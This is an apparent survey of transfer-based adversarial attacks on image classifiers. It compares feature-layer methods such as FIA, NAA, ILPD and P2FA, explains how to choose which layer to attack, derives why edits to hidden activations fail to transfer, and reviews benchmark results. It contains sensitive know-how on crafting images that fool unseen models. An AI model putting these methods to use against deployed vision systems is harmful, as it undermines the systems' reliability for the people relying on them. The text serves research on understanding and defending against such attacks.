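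FIA only approximates the substitute's logit, but this approximation could be closer to the target's logit than the substitute's exact logit is. Suppose the substitute's logit contains the term 0.8 · max(0, h₁ − 1). Lowering h₁ from 3 to 1 reduces the logit by 1.6, but lowering it further has no effect, so an exact logit attack stops lowering h₁ there. FIA's weight stays at 0.8, so FIA keeps lowering h₁, which wastes perturbation budget on the substitute. But if the target's logit contains the term 0.8 · max(0, h₁) instead, lowering h₁ from 1 to 0 reduces that logit by another 0.8.

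An experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues suggests that such differences do limit transfer. They ran I-FGSM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. When computing the substitute's gradient, they replaced either the pattern of active units in the upper layers or the gradient at the logits, p − Y, with the target's. Either replacement greatly improved transfer. Copying p − Y helped more in the first steps, and copying the active units helped slightly more by the end.

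A real attacker cannot access the target's values. But FIA averages the upper gradient over many copies of the image, in which different units are active, and leaves out the probabilities p. These two changes may partly explain why its adversarial examples transfer, although the experiment did not test FIA.

### Better weights

Much of the later work keeps FIA's weighted sum and changes the weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that a gradient can miss an important feature because of saturation. Suppose a feature h contributes min(h, 2) to the logit and has a value of 3. A small change to h doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero, but setting h to zero would lower the logit by 2.

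Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) avoids this by following the image as it brightens from black to its normal appearance. It averages the gradient over n points on the way and estimates the contribution of feature j as

Aⱼ = (hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(black image)) × average gradient for feature j.

In the example, assume that h rises steadily from 0 to 3. The gradient with respect to h is 1 for the first two thirds of the rise and 0 after that, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by 3 gives 2, which is the feature's full contribution.

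The exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every feature in the layer, which for a large layer means nearly a million gradients at each point on the path. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reduce this to one backward pass per point by assuming that how strongly the output depends on a feature is uncorrelated, along the path, with how fast that feature changes. They justify this by saying that the upper and lower parts of a network are independent, but this may not hold because both parts respond to the same image.

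NAA then minimises

Σ f₊(Aⱼ) over features with Aⱼ ≥ 0, minus γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ) over features with Aⱼ < 0.

The functions f₊ and f₋ can emphasize large contributions more or less than small ones, and γ balances weakening helpful features against strengthening harmful ones. If both functions leave their input unchanged and γ = 1, the objective is again a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so NAA is FIA with different weights and the derivation above applies.

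FIA and NAA both average gradients over darkened copies of the image. FIA blackens random pixels completely, while NAA dims the whole image evenly. In their criticism of FIA, Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe it as using the gradient at the original image, but its published algorithm uses only images with missing pixels. Their paper reports better transfer for NAA, but NAA does worse than FIA on VGG-16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

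Other methods get their weights from different images. Wang and colleagues describe several in their review:

- The Random Patch Attack (RPA) blackens square patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. A patch can hide a whole part of the object, such as an eye, whereas scattered missing pixels mostly disturb fine detail. With patches of one pixel, RPA would be much the same as FIA.
- The Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) updates the weights as the attack proceeds, using a running total. This makes it more like an ordinary output attack, which recomputes its gradient at every step.
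- DANAA follows NAA's approach but replaces the straight path from black to the original image with a curved one.
- MFAA combines gradients from several layers, working from the deeper ones to the shallower ones.

The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) calculates its weights from the images that an ordinary iterative attack produces along the way. These images show which features such an attack exploits on the substitute model, and BFA uses them to reduce the influence of features specific to that model. Like NAA, BFA treats helpful and harmful features separately. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, BFA had the highest average success rate of the attacks with this kind of objective, followed by P2FA.

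### Better steps through feature space

A linear function gives the same direction however far the features have moved, and changing the weights does not fix this. Two later methods address this problem in different ways.

Li, Guo and colleagues start from a weakness of the Intermediate Level Attack, which maximises a projection and so allows the feature change to deviate from the guide's direction as long as it is large enough. In a test on CIFAR-10, the deviation was small, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between the guide and the actual change. Yet feature changes that pointed exactly along the guide raised the target's loss more, even when they were smaller. The target had the same lower layers as the substitute, which isolates the effect of direction but makes the test easier than a real transfer attack. Some of the feature changes tested may also be impossible to produce with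 an allowed perturbation.

Their own method, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), searches for the direction and the size of the change together. It splits the substitute into lower layers h and upper layers G, where G now outputs all the logits, and solves

maximise L(G(h(x) + (1/γ)(h(x′) − h(x))), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

During the attack, the upper layers receive only a fraction 1/γ of the feature change. Suppose γ = 2 and the altered image has features (2, 1.2, 0.5, 1) instead of (3, 1, 0.5, 2). The attack passes the midpoint, (2.5, 1.1, 0.5, 1.5), to the upper layers and computes the loss from their output. To succeed under this loss, the perturbation has to fool the substitute with only half of its feature change. The finished image has the full change, which gives it some margin on a target whose decision boundary lies further away.

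The value of γ sets where ILPD falls between exact and approximate output attacks. At γ = 1, ILPD is an ordinary attack on the loss. As γ grows, ILPD computes the upper gradient at a point closer to the original features. In the limit, the upper gradient never changes during the attack, so the method is like FIA with cross-entropy in place of the logit and no averaging over altered images. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend γ between 2 and 10. When γ is very large, a feature change that raises the loss when small may not raise it when scaled up many times, because the upper layers are not linear.

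They also compared gradients on ten pairs of substitute and target models. The two models' gradients stayed better aligned under ILPD than under I-FGSM, especially after the first 20 steps. After 100 steps, ILPD's success rate was 4 percentage points higher than I-FGSM's. The substitute's predicted probabilities and active units in the upper layers also matched the target's more closely under ILPD, which fits their earlier experiment with replaced ingredients.

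Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature-layer attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of feature importance, however many steps they take in pixel space. In FIA's formula, for example, the weights never change, so all T steps optimize the same objective, and the extra steps only bring the pixels closer to meeting it.

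P2FA therefore changes the features first. It shifts them several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for an image whose features match the result. This search, called inversion, resembles the method of Sabour and colleagues, who made one image's features similar to another's. The attacker changes features directly only in the substitute model, as an intermediate calculation, and the target receives only the altered image.

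Sabour and colleagues found that an image within the perturbation budget may not be able to produce the desired features, especially at early layers. P2FA's extra steps can help only as far as the inversion preserves their effect.

One newer competitor changes where the attacker searches instead of what the attack measures. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses the original photograph into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack adjusts the code to solve

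maximise average of L(f(T(Dec(z))), y) − λ · (average amount by which pixel changes exceed ε),

where Dec is the decoder and T is a random change of size or cropping. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes in the image, which survive resizing better than fine noise.

The latent space in the attack's name belongs to the image generator, not the substitute. The objective is the substitute's cross-entropy, so this is a decision-layer attack with an unusual way of describing the perturbation. Shaar and colleagues report higher average success rates than P2FA, BFA and ILPD with each of three substitutes. But their attack only penalises changes larger than 16/255, whereas methods that clip the image rule them out, so it may have used a larger perturbation than the other three.

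## Which intermediate layer should be attacked?

Nearly every feature-layer attack requires the attacker to choose a layer, and a poor choice can cancel its whole advantage over an attack on the output. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, showed this with an early version of the Intermediate Level Attack. Their substitute was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and they attacked seven of its layers in turn. The table shows how accurate each model remained, so lower numbers mean a better attack:

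| Layer attacked | ResNet18 (substitute) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| Normalisation after it | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Block group 1 | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Block group 2 | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Block group 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Block group 4 | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
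| Logits | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| None (I-FGSM only) | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Group 3 was the best layer against all three targets. Attacking the next group fooled the substitute more often but transferred hardly better than I-FGSM. Zhang, Wu and colleagues similarly found that, for their attribution-based attack on Inception v3, deep layers were best for fooling Inception v3 itself and middle layers were best for transfer.

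### One best layer for every target

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested the Feature Distribution Attack, which makes an image's features at one layer resemble those of the target class, on three ImageNet networks. They attacked 14 layers of ResNet-50, 14 of DenseNet-121 and 10 of VGG19, and tested each network's adversarial examples on the other two.

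Intermediate layers gave the best targeted transfer in all three networks: block 12 of 16 in ResNet-50, layer 42 of 58 in DenseNet-121, and the sixth of the last eight convolutional layers in VGG19. "Intermediate" here means roughly three quarters of the way through the network, or later.

For a given substitute, the success rate varied with the attacked layer in much the same way whichever model was the target. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports the same pattern for other feature-layer attacks. Middle layers worked best for VGG19, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, while a deeper layer worked best for DenseNet-121.

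An attacker can't test each layer against a model they have no access to. But if the best layer depends only on the substitute, they can find it using two models they already have, one standing in for the target. In a follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 at each depth on 200 spare images, with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in target. They then used the same layers for attacks on VGG16, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2.

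All these models were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence about very different kinds of targets. The best layer can also change with the substitute's training. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on just 15 broad classes, block 14 ranked first in their search instead of block 12.

Zhao and colleagues found an earlier optimum in ResNet-50 when they compared its block groups using four untargeted feature-layer attacks. The second group, blocks 4 to 7, always worked best, and the last group did much worse than even the early layers. The attacker's goal may explain the difference. In the sweeps by Inkawhich and colleagues, attacks on early layers also caused many errors in the target model but seldom produced the chosen class. Any error is enough for an untargeted attack, whereas a targeted one probably needs a layer where the target class is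 already recognisable.

### Choosing a layer from the substitute alone

Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that doesn't need a second model:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM and record how far it moves the features at every layer.
2. Run the Intermediate Level Attack once for each candidate layer.
3. For each of these runs, divide the distance the features moved at every layer by the distance from step 1. This ratio is the "disturbance".
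4. Plot the disturbance against depth for each run, and choose the latest candidate layer whose curve still has a peak.

If I-FGSM moves the features of block group 3 by 10 units and the Intermediate Level Attack moves them by 25, the disturbance there is 2.5. A peak means that the attack moved the features much further than I-FGSM did. According to the earlier paper, the reason for taking the latest peak is that the remaining layers tend to dampen the disturbance, so fewer is better.

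On CIFAR-10, with MI-FGSM as the first attack, the rule selected the best layer for ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121 against every target. For GoogLeNet it selected layer 9, although layer 3 was best against all three targets. This error weakened the attack by at most 1.3 percentage points. With another output attack in place of MI-FGSM, using the wrong layer weakened it by up to 7.3 points.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives a more recent rule, for attacking models that take both images and text. It computes a gradient for each candidate layer and one for the final output, all on the unaltered image. It then uses these gradients to rank the layers and selects several high-ranking ones that are not too close together.

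### From general to specific features

The usual explanation for why attacks on middle layers transfer best is that features become more specific to the model with depth. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which most networks detect but which are not enough to determine the class. Middle layers respond to parts and concepts that are useful for the task, and late layers adapt these to one model's output. On this account, the best layer to attack is the latest one whose features other models still share.

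The idea goes back to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, copying three reduced it a little, and copying four to seven reduced it more.

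Part of this loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to one another during training. As a control, the researchers copied the lower layers of a network and retrained the rest on the same classes. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because the new upper layers could not relearn the match. This effect caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specific features dominated only at layers 6 and 7. Features were also more specific when the tasks were less alike. By the last copied layer, the loss was 8% when the classes were split at random and 25% when they were split into man-made and natural objects.

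Yosinski and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the task, whereas the two models in a typical transfer attack have learned the same task and differ in architecture. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore extended the idea, suggesting that features change with depth from task-specific to model-specific, and that the best layer to attack marks the turning point. But this account uses the best layer to locate the turning point, which is supposed to explain why that layer is best, so it needs separate evidence.

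Huang, Gu and colleagues separately attacked each of 256 channels in a single layer of ResNet18 and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Channels whose values varied most across the dataset gave the best transfer. They concluded that these channels carry information that models share, although they did not measure the sharing directly.

### Following an attack through both models

To see what happens between the pixels and the label, Inkawhich and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise a class from the feature map at a given depth. They used them to define the disruption at layer l as

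disruption = p(t | hₗ(x′)) − p(t | hₗ(x)),

where p(t | hₗ(x)) is the probability that the small classifier at layer l gives to the target class t. If it gives the target class 2% before the attack and 82% after, the disruption is 0.80. The researchers had access to both models, so they could measure disruption at every depth of the target as well as the substitute.

An output attack with momentum strongly disrupted the last few layers of the substitute but caused very little disruption anywhere in the target. Attacks on early layers caused disruption that faded with depth, while attacks on the best layers caused high disruption throughout both models. When VGG19 was the substitute, disruption in the targets never exceeded about 40%, compared with about 80% for the other two substitutes, which is consistent with VGG19's poor transfer. VGG19's features also separated the classes less clearly.

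High disruption at the attacked layer of the substitute model is expected, because the attack maximises the same probability used to measure disruption. Measurements on the target model are better evidence. They show that an output attack's effect on the substitute's last layers largely fails to transfer, but they don't explain why. Disruption also counts only movement towards the target class, so it misses the damage that lets early-layer attacks cause so many errors.

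The same researchers compared the small classifiers' predictions with the substitute's output on 500 images. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply just after the best layer to attack, which they took as a sign that later layers overfit the architecture. But the rise could simply mean that the classes are easier to recognise from later layers' features. Accurate models mostly agree on ordinary photographs, so a classifier that matches the substitute's output may match the target's just as well.

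### An explanation from the geometry of the attack

Huang and colleagues later gave a different explanation for their own attack, which in effect replaces the upper layers with a linear function. Deeper layers are better in two ways: the direction found by I-FGSM is closer to one that fools many models, and the remaining layers are more nearly linear. In the last few layers, though, the substitute's decision boundary becomes straighter than the boundary that other models share, and transfer falls.

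They tested both parts. When they took the direction from a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, the attack improved much more at early layers than at late ones, where the gain was slight. They also added three extra layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer fell less steeply towards the output when non-linear activations followed these layers than when the layers were purely linear.

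If this view is right, a middle layer could be best even if late features were no more specific to the model than middle ones. But this view does not easily explain the sweeps across layers by Inkawhich and colleagues, because their attack replaces the upper layers with a small non-linear network.

### Does the account fit other networks?

Direct comparisons of networks support this account for early layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews work on vision models and finds broad support for the view that early layers resemble other networks' early layers, and late layers their late ones. It also cites evidence that in language models the lower layers are generally more alike across architectures than the higher ones. Similarity alone would make the first layers the best to attack, but the attacked features must also affect the predicted class.

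*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large models: a convolutional classifier, a transformer classifier, the self-supervised DINOv2, and iGPT, trained to predict the next pixel. It tested whether images that are close together in one layer's features are also close together in another's. Layers at similar depths usually matched best, except in iGPT, whose layers all resembled the early layers of other models.

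In the early layers, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a simple property with it, such as colour warmth or texture, compared with 15.2% by chance. This share fell in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. Training to classify is therefore part of the reason that layers progress from simple properties to pure class information.

The evidence on late layers is less favourable to the idea that their features are specific to each model. For one photograph of a dog, two of the three closest neighbours were the same in the late layers of every model except iGPT. But this is only one image, and models that agree on natural photographs may still respond differently to a perturbation.

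Layer sweeps on other networks are more consistent about the end of the network than about which layer is best. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, transfer tended to rise with depth and dropped only at the final layer. In the ResNet18 table above, attacking the first convolution worked better than attacking block group 1, and GoogLeNet's best layer came well before the one the rule chose. A steady progression from generic to useful to model-specific features doesn't predict either of these last two results.

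*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) is only an apparent exception. It found that shallow layers worked best for seven of eight substitutes, but its method attacks the output while adding random noise to the features, so the chosen layer is where the noise is added, not where the objective is measured.

### Attacking several layers at once

An attacker could try to avoid choosing a single layer by attacking several together. In their follow-up, Inkawhich and colleagues summed the objectives of up to five layers. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and DenseNet-121 as the target, going from one layer to five nearly doubled the targeted success rate, from 19.4% to 38.6%. The extra layers had much less effect on the share of images that the target misclassified as any wrong class, which rose from 90.3% to 94.2%.

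The gains depended on which layers the attack included. With DenseNet-121 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the target, targeted success was 20.4% with one layer and 22.2% with three, but rose to 43.7% with four. The fourth layer added was layer 50 of 58, well past the best single layer. Disruption measurements suggest that it helped by keeping disruption high deeper into the network. After a single-layer attack, disruption fell sharply in the last few layers of both models, which means that the middle features resembled the target class but the output often did not.

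A late layer can therefore be useful in combination with others even if it is a poor choice on its own, but the attacker still has to find the combination. A greedy search started with the best single layer and repeatedly added whichever layer helped most. The benefit levelled off at five layers.

TAP adds up feature distances over many layers, which avoids the search for a single best layer but gains little. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the substitute, TAP fooled DenseNet121 on 77.0% of images and VGG19 on 77.6%, compared with 79.6% and 72.7% for the plain iterative attack. The Intermediate Level Attack, using only the second block group, reached 94.5% and 92.6%. The choice of layers may account for only part of the gap between TAP and the Intermediate Level Attack, because TAP also measures plain distance instead of following a guide.

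## If models share features, why do edits to hidden activations fail to transfer?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that an activation edit, a change made directly to a network's hidden values, usually doesn't work on other networks, even if they compute much the same features in their middle layers. According to the paper, attacks on representations transfer only when the models' internal geometries align, whereas attacks on the input transfer readily.

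The attack in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* changes an image's pixels until its features at one layer resemble those of a second image. The paper's title seems to imply that edits to hidden activations transfer, but the attack never overwrites a hidden value, which explains why it transfers when those edits do not.

### One function, two sets of coordinates

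Suppose the substitute computes a score f(x) = w · h(x), where h(x) is a list of features and w is the list of weights that turns them into a score. Choose any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Now build a second network with

h̃(x) = Q⁻¹h(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

Its score is w̃ · h̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹h(x) = w · h(x). The two networks give the same output for every possible image, so any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But an edit δ added to the hidden values changes the first score by w · δ and the second by

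w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ),

which is generally a different number.

For example, let the substitute have features (3, 1) and weights (2, −1), which give a score of 5. The second network turns every feature list by 90°, so it has features (−1, 3) and weights (1, 2), and its score is also 5. The attacker wants to lower the score:

| Change | Substitute's score | Second network's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
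| Pixel change that moves the substitute's features to (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Adding (−1, 0.5) to the hidden values | 2.5 | 5 |
| Adding (−0.5, −1) to the hidden values | 5 | 2.5 |

The edit in the third row has no effect on the second network. Rotating it by 90° gives the edit in the last row, which works on the second network but not on the substitute. So the attacker has correct information about the features, but in the substitute's coordinates rather than the second network's.

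### How much of an edit survives

A right angle may look like a convenient choice, but in a space with many dimensions it is close to typical. Let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, of H features. For a given length, the edit that changes the substitute's score most points along w. The share of its effect that reaches the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This is positive half the time and negative half the time, so the edit is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. The average size of the share, ignoring its sign, is about

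√(2 / (πH)).

ResNet18 passes 512 features to its last layer, and for H = 512 the formula gives 3.5%.

This average falls only with the square root of the dimension, so it is still 1.8% with 2,048 features, four times as many as 512. The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. The probability that a share of at least t survives, in either direction, is at most 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). The probability that at least a fifth of the effect survives is therefore less than 1 in 13,000 with 512 features and less than 1 in 10¹⁷ with 2,048.

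Attacking several substitutes at once would not help if each network has its own random rotation. Their hidden coordinates would have nothing in common for averaging to preserve, so an edit that works on seven networks would still point in a random direction for the eighth.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

In an earlier, 2025 version of the study, the researchers trained ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They optimised the perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on others. They added it either to the pixels or to the hidden values at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

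The pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. The activation edits could fool the networks they were made on but mostly failed on new ones. Adding more networks to the optimisation didn't seem to help, and a larger budget made the edits stronger only on the attacked networks. Edits at layer 1 occasionally transferred somewhat, perhaps because features so close to the pixels still differ little between networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that activation edits also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

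The experiment is weak evidence about how well small pixel changes transfer, because its perturbation budgets were large. They were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with no stated scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is 64/255 and the largest lets the attacker replace the whole picture. If the researchers standardised the pixel values, as is common with CIFAR-10, one unit is about a quarter of the range, and the budgets run from roughly 16/255 to 63/255. Even the smallest of these is about twice the 8/255 commonly used on this dataset. A perturbation this large, shared by 20 images, might contain visible parts of the chosen class.

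To judge whether activation edits transfer, we should mainly compare their success on the attacked networks with their success on new ones. This doesn't require matching the scales of pixels and hidden values. Hidden values have no fixed range, so a budget of 0.25 isn't equivalent across layers, and comparing an edit with a pixel perturbation at equal ε would not be very informative.

### What a feature-layer attack measures

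A feature-layer attack produces an image. If the target computes the same function as the substitute but in different hidden coordinates, like the second network above, that image will fool both networks or neither, whatever objective the attacker used. But the objective may still depend on the substitute's coordinates. If it does, attacks on two substitutes that compute the same function will produce different adversarial images, and part of each attack will reflect a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect any label.

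Write Δ = h(x′) − h(x) for the change in the substitute's features. The second network's features change by Q⁻¹Δ. A rotation preserves lengths, so if Q is a rotation,

‖Q⁻¹Δ‖ = ‖Δ‖.

Plain feature distance is then the same in both networks for every image, so the pixel change that maximises it in one also maximises it in the other.

This fails when Q stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one pixel change moves the substitute's two features by (1, 0) and another moves them by (0, 0.5). An objective that maximizes plain distance selects the first change. If the second network's scale for the second feature is ten times as large, the distances in that network are 1 and 5, and the same objective selects the second change.

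A gradient-weighted sum of features, as in FIA, does better. Let G be the layers above the attacked one, which need not be linear, and let w now be the gradient of G's output with respect to the features. The second network's upper layers compute G̃(h̃) = G(Qh̃), so by the chain rule their gradient is Qᵀw. The weighted sum of the feature changes is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹Δ) = wᵀQQ⁻¹Δ = w · Δ,

which is the same in both networks for any invertible Q. Each of the gradients that FIA averages picks up the same factor Qᵀ, so the average does too.

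The calculation also shows why an activation edit fails to transfer. In the weighted sum, the weights and the feature change are both in the second network's coordinates, so Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. With an edit, the weights are in the second network's coordinates but δ is still in the first network's, so a factor of Q remains.

The same reasoning covers the other objectives from the earlier sections. In this table, "yes" means that the objective favours the same images after the change of coordinates:

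| Objective | Features reordered | Each feature rescaled | Features rotated | Any invertible Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate-level perturbation decay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain distance | yes | no | yes | no |
| Intermediate Level Attack | yes | no | yes | no |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | yes | no | no | no |

Perturbation decay passes the test because it feeds the shrunken feature change through the network's own upper layers, which undo Q. The Intermediate Level Attack takes the dot product of two feature changes, which only a rotation preserves in general. The Feature Disruptive Attack compares individual channels with their mean, so mixing the channels changes which ones count as strong.

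The table is a poor guide to which attack transfers best. Plain distance and the Intermediate Level Attack have identical rows, but in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the Intermediate Level Attack did far better than TAP, which relies partly on plain distance.

### Which changes of coordinates are realistic?

Random rotations make the mathematics easy, but most image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A general rotation applied before ReLU is not equivalent to any linear change applied after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible linear changes with such an equivalent are reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) names the same two types of change as the main ones for fully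 connected ReLU networks.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining could undo random rotations of the hidden values in a small CIFAR-10 network. One layer at a time, they rotated the values just before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the layers above it. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

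So two ReLU networks that compute the same function need not differ by a random rotation. For activation edits this hardly matters, because reordering the units can be enough to ruin them. If an edit points along w and the second network has the same units in a random order, the average share of the effect that survives is the square of the mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. That is zero when positive and negative weights balance. (If all the weights have the same sign, much of the effect survives.)

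Rescaling hidden activations matters more for the choice of attack objective. In a ReLU network, it leaves the output unchanged if the next layer compensates, but it changes the unweighted distance between activations. The image whose activations are furthest from the original's can therefore differ between two substitute models with identical outputs, while FIA's weighted sum is the same in both.

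### Real networks match only roughly

Trained networks are not exact copies of one another with the units reordered and rescaled, even when they share an architecture. Godfrey and colleagues joined the lower layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the upper layers of another trained from a different seed. The combined network lost little accuracy when a trained linear map connected the two parts. When the map could only reorder and rescale units, the network lost up to about 10% accuracy at most layers, clearly more than with the full linear map.

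A rotation can nevertheless be a good approximation for the final features. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the features of six pretrained image models, then gave each classifier the features of a different model. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. After they standardised the features and fitted a rotation using images that both models had processed, accuracy rose to 93%, close to the 95% that classifiers reached on their own model's features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same steps raised accuracy from 7% to 71%, compared with 76% on the model's own features. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) similarly describes feature spaces with shared meaning as differing mainly by maps that preserve angles.

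These results come close to demonstrating the argument about edits directly, though they involve whole feature lists rather than small changes. The models contain nearly the same information about the classes, but a classifier trained on one model's coordinates does little better than chance on another's. An attacker could in principle use the fitted map to translate an activation edit, but fitting the map requires the target's hidden values for many images, and an attacker who can read those doesn't need a substitute model.

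Networks' features still differ after the best rotation. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five small networks on handwritten digits until the features of each class had almost shrunk to a single point, a state in which separately trained networks approach a common geometry. After alignment, the error in reconstructing one network's features from another's was still about 13%. They could also identify the source network in all 20 ordered pairs from how a classifier layer behaved on another network's features. The remaining differences are therefore systematic, even in a setting that favours agreement.

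We can add such a leftover to the derivation. Let the target's features be Q⁻¹h(x) + r(x), where r(x) is whatever the best map misses, and let the target's upper layers have gradient w̃ = Qᵀw as before. The weighted sum of the target's feature changes becomes

w · Δ + w̃ · (r(x′) − r(x)).

The attacker's objective contains only the first term. A perturbation can make that term large while the second term cancels much of the gain, and the attacker cannot detect this from the substitute. The target's upper layers may also weight the features differently, so that w̃ ≠ Qᵀw, which adds further error.

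The similarity of two networks on ordinary photographs doesn't limit r on adversarial ones, because an attack searches for unusual inputs. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, checked this for pairs of digit classifiers with the same architecture. The two networks' late features were almost linearly related on both ordinary and adversarial images. Penalising this correlation during training made pixel attacks transfer considerably less between the two, although the difference shrank at larger budgets. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so the networks had learned different ways to do the task equally well.

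For ImageNet models with different architectures, r must often be large. If two networks were exact re-expressions of each other, an attack would succeed equally often on both, but images made by running the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50 seldom fool a vision transformer.

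## Do feature-layer attacks transfer better in a fair test?

Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) and reported that it raised the average transfer success rate on normally trained models by 9.5 percentage points. Two later benchmarks tested FIA alongside many other attacks. In one, FIA fooled a vision transformer far more often than momentum (MI-FGSM) or random resizing did. In the other, it did little better than momentum and worse than random resizing.

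### FIA's original test

Wang, Guo and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs on four substitutes, using ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They tested each set on six other networks. The strongest rival was PIDIM, an output attack that combines random resizing with a step that spreads excess perturbation over neighbouring pixels. Averaging their results over the six targets gives:

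| Substitute | Momentum | PIDIM | Plain feature distance | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 36.7% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 46.6% | 65.1% | 57.0% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 85.6% | 70.2% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 91.1% | 74.2% | 96.0% |

FIA's lead over PIDIM averages about 7 points, but it is over 12 points with Inception v3 as the substitute and under 2 with ResNet-152. Plain feature distance, the objective of Naseer and colleagues, did worse than PIDIM every time and worse than momentum on VGG-16, so working on features was not enough by itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues also compared three versions of their own objective. Weighting features by gradients averaged over masked images clearly worked better than using gradients from the original image or no gradient weights.

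The comparison favoured FIA in two ways. The researchers chose its layer and the share of pixels to drop based on success against target models, which a real attacker cannot do. FIA also averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the image, whereas random resizing normally uses one copy per step. When Zhao and colleagues gave random resizing 20 copies instead of one, its success rate against ResNet-50, using images crafted on Inception v3, rose from 65.4% to 76.5%, a bigger gain than FIA's inventors reported.

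Such problems are common in this literature. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* also found that some methods needed more reasonable and thorough evaluation.

### Two benchmarks with different answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to give every attack its best settings. They reduced each one to its core technique, without its inventors' additions, and measured how transfer changed with the number of steps. Momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and then often got worse, so they ran for ten. Feature-layer attacks and input transformations kept improving for longer, so they ran for 50. Each input transformation used five copies of the image, and most feature-layer attacks used the second block group of the substitute model, ResNet-50. The test images were 5,000 photographs four convolutional networks all labelled correctly.

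Under these conditions, FIA fooled a vision transformer on 61.8% of images, and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) did so on 55.0%. The rates were 36.9% for random resizing, 31.4% for momentum and 21.2% for the plain iterative attack. Changing the substitute worked even better. The two versions of RFA, which attacks the output of an adversarially trained model, reached 63.1% and 73.3%. FIA had no advantage on targets more like the substitute. Random resizing fooled DenseNet121 on 99.0% of images and VGG19 on 99.1%, compared with 97.5% and 97.1% for FIA.

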